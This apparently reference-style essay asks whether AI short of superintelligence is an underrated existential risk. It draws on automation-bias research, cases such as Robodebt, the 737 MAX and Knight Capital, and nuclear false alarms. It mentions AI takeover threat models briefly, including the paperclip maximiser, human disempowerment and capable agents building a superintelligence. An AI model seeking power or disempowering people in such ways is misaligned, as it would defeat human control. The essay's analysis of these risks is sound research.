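# Is the danger of AI short of superintelligence underestimated in debates about existential risk?

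## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or irreparably damages humanity's prospects. Much of the writing about it concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outdo people at nearly everything. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) set out the standard argument to look for weaknesses in it, and the argument's first two steps both start from the assumption that someone builds superhuman systems.

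Some philosophers, economists and scientists think the emphasis on superintelligence is a mistake. They see the AI that already screens benefit claims, trades shares and writes software as the nearer danger, or the greater one, and think talk of superintelligence draws attention away from it. People often summarise this view as "fear stupid machines, not clever ones". The slogan combines claims about what machines can do, a claim about how attention works and a recommendation about what to do next, and one can accept some of these and reject the rest. The key terms are also ambiguous. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the danger is underestimated, because one counts a collapse of civilisation as "existential" and the other does not.

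### Superintelligence and what falls short of it

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out many of the arguments people still use. *Hyper Intelligence*, a reference page from IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, gives the definition as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a chess program that no human can beat, because it excels in only one domain. It also excludes a system that only matches a good professional at every office job, even though such a system would transform the economy.

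There is no established term for all AI short of superintelligence. "Subintelligent AI" is a rare expression, and it works only if readers don't take it to mean "stupid". In any single domain, such a system may perform worse than most people, about as well as they do, better than any of them, or as well as possible. But it cannot be far better than people in nearly all domains at once.

AI short of superintelligence includes at least three kinds of system, which are dangerous for different reasons. *Unreliable automation* is a system that someone has allowed to make decisions it is not competent to make. *Savant software* greatly exceeds humans in one or a few domains and is useless elsewhere; the term comes from John Sotos's *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). A *capable agent* is a general-purpose system that is not superintelligent but carries out long tasks with tools,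 such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal.

Suppose a welfare office buys a program to detect benefit fraud. In this invented example, the program correctly classifies 95 per cent of honest claims and 95 per cent of fraudulent ones, and 10,000 claims in a million are fraudulent. It will flag 9,500 fraudulent claims, along with 5 per cent of the 990,000 honest ones, which is 49,500. About five in six of the people it flags will therefore have done nothing wrong. The list is still useful for deciding which files a caseworker should open first, since the caseworker will find fraud about sixteen times as often as by opening files at random. But if the office lets the program stop payments by itself, 49,500 honest claimants lose their benefits. The program is equally accurate in both uses, but it is unreliable automation only in the second, because of what the office allows it to do.

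A protein-folding predictor, by contrast, is savant software. It works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks far faster than laboratory work can, and it does little else. It takes no action in the world. It gives a structure to a scientist, and people then decide whether to use it to make a medicine or something harmful. If such a program is dangerous, it is because people can use its accurate results to do harm.

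A coding agent of 2026 is an example of the third kind, a capable agent. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, reads through an existing program, writes new code, runs it, looks at the errors and tries again, often for a long time and with access to live systems. The same agent may also be unreliable automation if it is given sole charge of an unfamiliar power station, so the three kinds overlap, and how a system is classified depends partly on its job. The upper border, with superintelligence, is also less firm than the definition suggests. As agents improve in one field after another, people will disagree about when they have met the "virtually all domains" standard, and both sides could claim a catastrophe near the border as an example.

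The three cases differ in three ways that the slogan about stupid machines does not separate. Capability is what a system can do. Authority is what it can do in the world without a person checking first. Scale of deployment is how many decisions it makes, and in how many places. The number of uncorrected mistakes is roughly the number of decisions, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong ones that nobody catches. Capability affects only the share that are wrong, and growth in the other two terms can easily outweigh an improvement there. Scale also makes errors more uniform, because a program used in a thousand offices makes the same mistake in all of them at once, while a thousand caseworkers would make different ones.

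The ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence*, an explainer from an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, similarly distinguishes capability from autonomy and notes that different levels of each bring different risks. At low autonomy, when people use a system as a consultant, the risk is that they trust it too much. This complicates the idea of authority a little, because a caseworker with four hundred flags to clear by Friday may approve every one, and then the program's output determines the decisions even though the caseworker formally makes them.

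Arguments about superintelligence mostly concern what would happen if AI reached the top of the capability scale. The critics mostly focus on the other two scales, which can rise even when capability stays the same.

### What counts as existential

The most widely used definition of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines it as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). An existential catastrophe is the destruction of that potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes a worldwide collapse of civilisation from which humanity could never recover, and a permanent global dystopia. He excludes "new dark ages" because, though terrible, they would not rule out recovery.

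Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the alternative definitions. She argues that a definition based on extinction alone is too narrow, because people who study these risks care at least as much about outcomes that are about as bad without killing everyone. Her examples are a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. She proposes counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. For AI short of superintelligence, the totalitarian case is perhaps the most important of the three, since a regime could use surveillance software to hold power for a very long time,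 and the software would not need to be more intelligent than the people being monitored.

"Global catastrophe" is a broader and vaguer term than "existential risk". It covers events that gravely harm civilisation across the world, whether or not it recovers. Legislators have not always distinguished the two. A 2022 bill in the U.S. Congress grouped them together as threats that could cause "significant harm or destruction of human civilization at the global scale" or lead to extinction.

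Another set of invented numbers shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose that over the next century there is a 10 per cent chance that failures of ordinary AI cause civilisation to collapse worldwide, and that one such collapse in twenty is permanent. Suppose also that superintelligence carries a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction. If only permanent losses count, ordinary AI contributes 0.5 per cent, and superintelligence is six times the larger danger. If any collapse counts, ordinary AI contributes the full 10 per cent and is more than three times the larger danger. The ranking reverses even though the probabilities are the same in both calculations. With these figures, the two dangers are equal when the chance that a collapse is permanent reaches 30 per cent. For anyone who uses Ord's definition, the main question is therefore how often a collapsed civilisation would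 recover, which is a question about history and human resilience.

Greaves points out that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know that it was permanent, and neither could someone living in the ruins of a collapse. The most either could say is that the future had lost a large share of its expected value. Some of the definitions of existential catastrophe she considers are framed as a loss of *expected* value. On such a definition, a collapse with good but uncertain prospects of recovery is a borderline case of existential catastrophe.

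The choice of threshold depends on what one values. Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live has reason to treat a permanent loss as far worse than a temporary one, since nearly all of those people are still to come. Greaves notes that it is less clear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by their effect on particular people. To someone who cares mainly about people now alive, a collapse that kills billions is about equally bad whether civilization recovers in five centuries or never does. That person can hold that ordinary AI is the greater danger for reasons that would not persuade Ord.

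Ord's framework accounts for recoverable harm through the idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. His leading example is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the prospect of such a war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or more than one percentage point. He presents these figures as his own judgements. On these figures, a danger that would not itself end humanity's prospects could still add more to existential risk than several that would. AI that set off wars or gradually weakened governments might be a risk factor of this kind.

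### Early statements of the view

In 2015 the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers, "What do you think about machines that think?" Bostrom's book had come out a few months earlier, and several well-known people had said they were alarmed. A number of respondents argued that the alarm was about the wrong thing.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) compared the idea of machines surpassing and ruling their makers to an urban legend. He wrote that the alarm distracts people from a disaster that needs no further breakthrough, because they are about to hand control over much of their lives to artificial agents that cannot think. He said the real danger is "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Most of his essay, though, is about competent machines. Handing over control to them is hard to resist because each step makes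 sense. Nobody does long arithmetic on paper when a calculator is quicker, and satellite navigation keeps better track of where drivers are than they do. Once a diagnostic system is more reliable than any human diagnostician, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

Dennett saw nothing wrong with this, provided that people do not credit the machines with more understanding than they have and do not let their own skills waste away. He thought the first condition very hard to meet, and cited Eliza, an early conversation program by Joseph Weizenbaum, as long-standing evidence of the tendency to overestimate machines. Misplaced trust does harm when a machine is worse than its users think, whereas skills fade fastest when the machine is excellent, because nobody practises what it always gets right, and the harm comes when it fails. As an example of dependence, he claimed that people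 rely on the Internet so heavily that the panic following a crash could destroy society within days. He gave no evidence for that timetable, but the worry about dependence does not rest on it, and applies even to machines that understand what they are doing.

Tecumseh Fitch, a cognitive biologist at the University of Vienna, reached a related conclusion by a more unusual argument in *Nano-Intentionality* (2015). Living cells rearrange their own material form in response to events, and a silicon chip cannot. Without that capacity, he argued, computation has no meaning of its own and machines do not think. He therefore did not fear an uprising, but he did fear a catastrophic failure caused by "multiple minor bugs in over-empowered, interconnected silicon systems", and he thought the global financial crisis had given a taste of this. His case against fearing superintelligence depends on the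 biology and is weak, because a system could do great damage whether or not its symbols mean anything to it. His warning about networks does not depend on the biology, and it is more original, because no single component has to fail badly and testing each system separately would not reveal the problem. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has since used the term "accumulative risk" for the more general possibility that many small disruptions add up to a catastrophe.

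Richard Thaler, the Chicago economist, is often included in this group, but he belongs there only in part. His Edge contribution called fears of a computer takeover premature and described the Flash Crash of 2010, in which badly designed trading algorithms drove share prices down for a few minutes, as an illustration of "artificial stupidity". But he was more disturbed by people's refusal to use simple statistical models that outperform experts at routine decisions, such as detecting fraud, judging the severity of a tumour and hiring staff. His evidence included recruiters who still rely on interviews that predict almost nothing, and American football coaches who kept punting too often for years after an economist had shown it to be a mistake.

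Thaler's point applies to the fraud detector. Whether 49,500 wrongful flags make the program too unreliable to use depends partly on how many the caseworkers would have raised without it. If they would have raised 80,000, removing the program does more harm than keeping it. A critic of automation has to show that the machine is worse than the human arrangement it replaces, or that its errors are of a worse kind, such as errors that are harder to appeal or that all go in the same direction.

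When these replies were written, even some of the people building ambitious AI systems thought human-level AI was far off. The full set of answers, which opens with one by Noga Arikha (2015), includes a joint contribution from the founders of the AI company DeepMind. They wrote that human-level AI was not just around the corner, and they expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers". The physicist Freeman Dyson doubted that thinking machines were likely in the foreseeable future. In 2015 one could therefore focus on the nearer danger simply because the danger from superintelligence looked remote. That reason weakens as AI progresses, but Dennett's and Fitch's warnings about dependence and interconnection do not rely on it.

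The best-known version of the view is a sentence by Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. People fear that computers will become smart enough to take control, he wrote, but the real problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the ...". The sentence is on page 286 of his book *The Master Algorithm*, according to *Master Algorithm*, reading notes by the blogger iconix (2017). The book was published in Britain on 22 September 2015, according to Gilbey's review *The Master Algorithm* in *Times Higher Education*. The second half of the remark had appeared by 30 April that year, when UW CSE (2015), the news page of Domingos's department, quoted it from that day's issue of the campus newspaper, *The Daily*.

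The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used the sentence to argue for restraint, a use its author did not give it. She quoted it in the *New York Times* to support the view that the most dangerous thing about AI is people's readiness to give it too much trust and autonomy without knowing its limits. The novelist Arnon Grunberg copied out the passage in *Smart*, on his blog. Mitchell also argues for restraint in a passage from her book *Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*. There she describes machines "making decisions that they do not have the intelligence to make" and calls this a tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss.

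Domingos favoured making AI more capable. A few pages before the famous sentence, according to iconix, he put the chance that an AI equipped with his "master algorithm" would take over the world at zero. In his 2018 Scientific American essay, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, he warned against complacency because AI systems lack common sense and make errors no human would, but he also wrote that the more powerful people can make them, the better. If the trouble with computers is that they are stupid, the natural remedy is to make them smarter. Anyone who quotes Domingos in favour of caution therefore has to add a premise he rejected, that more capable AI would bring dangers of its own.

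"Stupid" is also ambiguous in these discussions. Reason's *How Artificial Stupidity Can Kill Us All* argues that the real danger is "powerful dumb" machines, and draws on Quentin Hardy, a technology reporter at the *New York Times* who worried about programs over-optimised for one task. One of its examples is Bostrom's imaginary machine that is told to make paper clips and converts the Earth into them. But Bostrom devised that machine to show what a system of overwhelming ability might do with a badly chosen goal. The machine is stupid only in the sense that its goal is foolish; it is better than any living person at achieving that goal. Fear of such machines is therefore fear of superintelligence, and does not support the claim that lesser systems deserve more attention.

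### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the slogan goes something like this:

1. AI short of superintelligence can cause or enable an existential catastrophe.
2. That danger is nearer, or larger, than the danger from superintelligence.
3. Attention to superintelligence reduces the attention that the danger from lesser systems gets.
4. People who want to reduce existential risk should therefore shift their priorities towards lesser systems.

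Few of the writers above assert all four. Dennett comes closest because he clearly states the third, but he describes the destruction of society without asking whether it would be permanent. Thaler says only that the fear of a takeover is premature.

The first premise is modest, and many people who prioritize the risk from superintelligence accept it. Someone can believe that a narrow biological tool might help somebody start a terrible pandemic and still think superintelligence is ten times more likely to cause human extinction. The verb "enable" also makes the premise easier to satisfy than it looks. Greaves imagines someone who helps a stranger across the road and, through an unforeseeable chain of consequences, brings about a permanent dictatorship a century later. It would be strange to call that act a catastrophe, so one remedy she considers is to count an event as a catastrophe only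 if the path from it to the loss is reasonably predictable, or would survive small changes in the circumstances. The premise needs a similar test for software. Without one, a spreadsheet used by a dictator's finance ministry would count as enabling the dictatorship, and the premise would be true but useless.

The word "enable" raises another difficulty, because lesser systems may help create a superintelligence. If capable agents do the research that produces a superintelligence, and the superintelligence causes a disaster, both camps can cite the disaster as an example of the danger they emphasize. Anyone who estimates the two dangers separately and adds them up must decide which estimate includes this case, so that it is counted only once.

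In the second premise, a danger can be "nearer" without being "larger". Unreliable automation is already doing harm, but the harm so far is far from existential. Nearness also doesn't determine what to work on today, because a danger fifteen years away that takes twenty years to prepare for is already urgent. "Larger" compares the danger from ordinary systems with the danger from superintelligence, so the premise could come true because superintelligence turned out to be safe or impossible, even if the danger from ordinary systems did not increase. Much of the 2015 writing supports the premise in this indirect way.

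The third premise concerns newspapers, legislatures and research budgets, so knowledge of AI does little to settle it. It could be false even if the first two are true, for instance if people drawn to the subject by fear of superintelligence stay to work on other risks. It could also be true if the first is false. The complaint is at least as old as the slogan. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers thought Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction, and an essay in Noema revived the complaint in 2023, with a focus on regulators.

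The fourth premise does not follow from the other three, despite its "therefore". The argument moves from "this danger is larger and people neglect it" to "work on it next" without showing what the next unit of effort would achieve. Money may be better spent on a smaller danger with a cheap remedy than on a large one that nobody knows how to reduce. Sotos at least starts from the right place, which is that humanity has many threats to deal with and limited resources for them. The recommendation can be sound even if the second premise is wrong, provided that work on lesser systems is neglected and effective enough. It can also be sound for reasons unrelated to existential risk, since people who lose their income to a faulty program deserve attention whether or not civilisation is at stake.

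A danger is "underestimated" only if someone judges it to be smaller than it is. This differs from being "under-discussed", since a person may talk constantly about one danger and still judge another accurately.

If the charge is against the general public, it concerns what people believe after years of films and headlines about robots. If it is against governments, it can be tested by looking at what they have asked for. A 2022 American law requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty years. The research organisation RAND (2024) presents the results in a report that lists AI beside asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Superintelligence does not dominate the report's discussion of AI, which covers nuclear war,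 pandemics, environmental damage and the disruption of government, the economy and infrastructure, with human disempowerment as one further item.

The charge is better supported against researchers on existential risk, given how they have tended to frame the basic argument. Yet Ord's risk factors show that they had a category for indirect harm by 2020, so the complaint must be that they put too little in it. Some of them make the reverse complaint. In the discussion beneath *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant agreed that many people think superintelligence is impossible and "massively underrate risk from AI" as a result. Both complaints can be correct, because they are about different people. In 2015 it may have been fair to say that the circle around Bostrom thought too little about ordinary software. That criticism would not have applied to the AI researchers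 whom *The New Yorker* described at a time when their systems could barely guide a robot to open a door.

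## Unreliable automation that is given too much authority

Among systems short of superintelligence, unreliable automation comes closest to what Dennett had in mind when he warned about clueless machines. The worst of these machines don't necessarily do the most damage, because people soon notice when a machine is bad and keep an eye on it. A machine that is right nearly all the time is harder to supervise, and psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have spent more than forty years working out why.

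### How accuracy can make errors more dangerous

A more accurate program can do more harm if people check it less carefully, as some invented figures show. Suppose a program errs in 20 per cent of cases, so the clerks who use it check everything and catch 95 per cent of its errors. That leaves 1 per cent of cases wrong. Its successor errs in only 2 per cent of cases, but after a few months with little trouble the clerks catch only 10 per cent of its errors. That leaves 1.8 per cent of cases wrong, nearly twice as many as before. With these figures, the new program does more harm than the old one once the clerks catch fewer than half of its errors.

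The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why checking declines in her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and flight decks. Designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks nobody could automate and also has to monitor the machine. Both jobs turn out to be harder than the old one.

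Experiments on vigilance showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task", because even an attentive operator cannot check the machine's decisions as they happen. The company installed the machine because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and has little basis for doing so if human judgement was too poor for the job in the first place.

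Taking over from the automation is no easier. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots the target. After months of only monitoring, the practised operator may perform like a beginner. He also has little sense of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants used to arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to learn this, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be corrected, so the operator takes over late and in unusual conditions. Bainbridge thought the supervisors of her day relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which their successors would not have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, might therefore require the most spending on operator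 training.

She argued from experience and from other people's experiments, but there is now some direct evidence from medicine of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so part of the fall may have other causes.

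Psychologists distinguish two kinds of over-reliance. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little. Automation bias means following its wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Laziness is therefore an unlikely explanation. Attention is limited, and it makes sense to direct it to tasks where errors are more common than on a reliable machine.

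A meta-analysis of 18 experiments measured the resulting trade-off. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did, from collecting and interpreting information to choosing an action and carrying it out. They then correlated those ranks with people's performance, on a scale from +1 (the two orders match) to −1 (they are reversed). While the automation worked, people performed better with more of it (+0.51). In the nine experiments where it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, those who had had more automation performed worse (−0.34). The contrast was much sharper in a subset of six experiments that compared automation that only informs with automation that also chooses, with correlations of +0.68 when it worked and −0.90 when it failed. Performance after a failure seems to suffer most when automation goes from describing a situation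 to deciding what to do about it, which gives it more authority.

The last two figures deserve caution because the researchers chose the subset after seeing the data and most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, discussing the same 18 studies, doubt more broadly that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. A nuclear control room may therefore be more or less safe than the laboratory results suggest.

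### Over-reliance on language models

Unlike a gauge, a chatbot gives reasons for its answers, and its prose is equally confident whether they are right or wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how this affects judgement in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the experimenters secretly controlled. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting it also raised their confidence, even after errors.

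Taken at face value, these figures help explain why over-reliance is so persistent. A gain of 25 points and a loss of 15 balance out when the chatbot is right 37.5 per cent of the time. A more accurate chatbot improves the average result, even for people who use it as carelessly as these participants did. Relying on it usually helps, and the harm is concentrated in the cases where it fails.

People can protect themselves from bad advice by declining to answer, but AI appears to make them less likely to do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that a language model would nearly always get wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, while people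 who could ask for AI advice declined 3 per cent of the time. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones helped a little. When a reminder of the money preceded every question, people with AI declined 8 per cent of the time instead of 2, still far below the 41 per cent among paid participants without AI. The experiments show that people with AI did not recognise that they didn't know the answers, but they don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to make it fail.

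To learn to recognise unreliable advice, people need to find out that they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions with an assistant that, depending on the group, argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed the always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38 per cent. Participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against, since the questions were hard and students in a preliminary test scored only 47 per cent when choosing between two options. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment,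 people rejected faulty advice only 42 per cent of the time even with a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback, up from 20 per cent without them, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Training in AI doesn't guarantee protection either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had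 completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about fictional patients than those whose suggestions had no such errors.

The evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. However, the trial did not test whether doctors would catch a planted error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. An institution can change all of these, so over-reliance depends partly on design.

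### Five failures

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, estimated people's fortnightly earnings by dividing their annual earnings by 26. The tax office had annual figures, but benefits depended on what a person had earned each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income would have earned A$26,000 that year. The program would have averaged this to A$1,000 a fortnight and counted thirteen fortnights of undeclared earnings.

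Officials had previously checked such mismatches with employers. Under Robodebt, the welfare agency instead sent the recipient a letter. Disproving the figure often required payslips several years old, and if the recipient could not do so, the agency raised a debt and could pass it to collectors. Government lawyers had doubted the method's legality as early as 2014, and recipients noticed the fault almost at once. Newspapers were reporting it widely by January 2017, but the government kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded a court case. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Two young men took their own lives after learning of their debts, and their mothers gave evidence to a royal commission.

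Human review can leave many errors uncorrected when software determines how cases are assessed, as it did with MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims. The state reviewed the system's fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 and concluded that about 93 per cent of those made by the computer alone were wrong, as were nearly half of those in which an employee had taken some part.

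On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, switched on new trading software. In the next 45 minutes, according to an essay on Edge, the software made more than four million deals and $7 billion in mistaken trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, later found that Knight had installed the new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders triggered an old function that no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept trading. The software had authority to send orders straight to the exchanges, with no limit that would have halted it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those began to malfunction too.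 Knight lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

A trader could have made a similar mistake by hand. Thaler noted on Edge that people with "fat fingers" sometimes enter enormous orders by accident, but no trader could have repeated the mistake four million times in one morning.

The fault in the Boeing 737 MAX lay in a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, could act repeatedly, and did not appear in the pilots' manuals. On 28 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air jet gave false readings, and the crew landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the motors that MCAS was driving. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain countered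 the software more than twenty times before the plane crashed and killed all 189 people on board. Boeing and the American regulator then told pilots how to respond. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel, and another 157 people died. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days. The American authorities cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once for each event.

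The 737 MAX crashes closely match Bainbridge's account. The pilots took over in the worst conditions, with little time and without understanding the system they were trying to counteract. The crashes also show that having a human who can intervene may offer little protection. Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise the fault and respond within seconds.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was over faster and did less lasting damage. American regulators traced it to a fund's automated program for selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program set its selling rate at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, to about 9 per cent below its opening level. Then a safeguard at the Chicago exchange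 paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades. The extent of the program's role is disputed, and prosecutors later charged a London trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to the crash.

Robodebt, Knight's order router and MCAS involved no machine learning. Neither did the selling program in the Flash Crash, which followed a fixed rule, though some of the firms trading against it may have used statistical models. The cases are still relevant to AI because they show that authority is enough to make simple software dangerous, and that the harm depends on how quickly someone can stop it. Investigators could trace these failures to a faulty line of code, a server that had not been updated or a single sensor, but a failure in a neural network may have no such identifiable source.

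The five-second pause did more good than any of the human operators. Bainbridge had argued that a failure too fast for people to handle needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that people should not build the plant if they cannot provide that response and a failure would be unacceptable.

### When many users depend on one system

None of the five failures came anywhere near ending civilisation. In each case the outside world kept working, including courts, investors, other airlines and other exchanges. Correlated failure, in which many users fail together because they rely on the same component, threatens that outside world.

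Suppose a thousand hospitals each run different software, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing its systems in a given year. On average ten will fail each year, in different weeks, and their neighbours can take the patients. If all thousand run the same software, with the same 1 per cent chance of failing, the average is still ten a year. But in 99 years out of a hundred nothing happens, and in the remaining year all the hospitals close at once and have nowhere to send their patients. An official who looks only at the average will see no difference between the two arrangements, and in most years the shared software will look safer because no hospital fails.

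The nearest real example is the failure of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it disabled 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half. Shared software also had an advantage here, since the company only had to find one fault and write one correction. But staff had to restart many of the machines by hand, one at a time, so the repair spread much more slowly than the fault had.

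AI could make such dependence harder to see, because products with different names may share a model or have been trained on much of the same data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. An office that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

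However, a correlated failure usually ends when someone switches the system off. It threatens humanity's long-term prospects only if something irreversible happens first. Very few automated systems are connected to an action of that kind, and nuclear forces are the clearest exception.

### Nuclear warning and command

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine can arrive much sooner. Both countries have kept missiles ready to launch before incoming warheads land. A leader who receives a warning may therefore have less than ten minutes to decide whether to believe it, and that decision depends on computers that detect, filter and display the signs of an attack.

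These systems have failed several times. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning centre, and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents filled the displays with changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors were detecting no missiles.

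On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radar could not have confirmed or refuted the warning for several more minutes.

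In 1979 and 1980, people caught the error by checking a separate source of information. Petrov had no such source in time, and he caught the error because he distrusted the machine. The experiments on complacency suggest that such distrust is fragile. Operators of a warning system that had worked flawlessly for twenty years would have every reason to believe its next alarm. They also get hardly any of the feedback that taught people in the study by Jones and colleagues to discount a bad adviser, because no real attack has ever come.

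The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first joint statement of this kind by American and Chinese leaders. Russia took part in neither the 2022 commitments nor the 2024 statement. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. According to most accounts, a crew in a bunker would still have to take the last step. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

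The word "informing" matters in the American pledge because it extends the pledge beyond the launch decision. A pledge that covered only that decision would be kept even if a president personally ordered a launch after reading an AI-written summary of a false alarm. The failures of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all occurred before any launch decision, in the information people were given. But even the American wording promises only that a person will take part, and Michigan's fraud findings show that this can be a weak safeguard.

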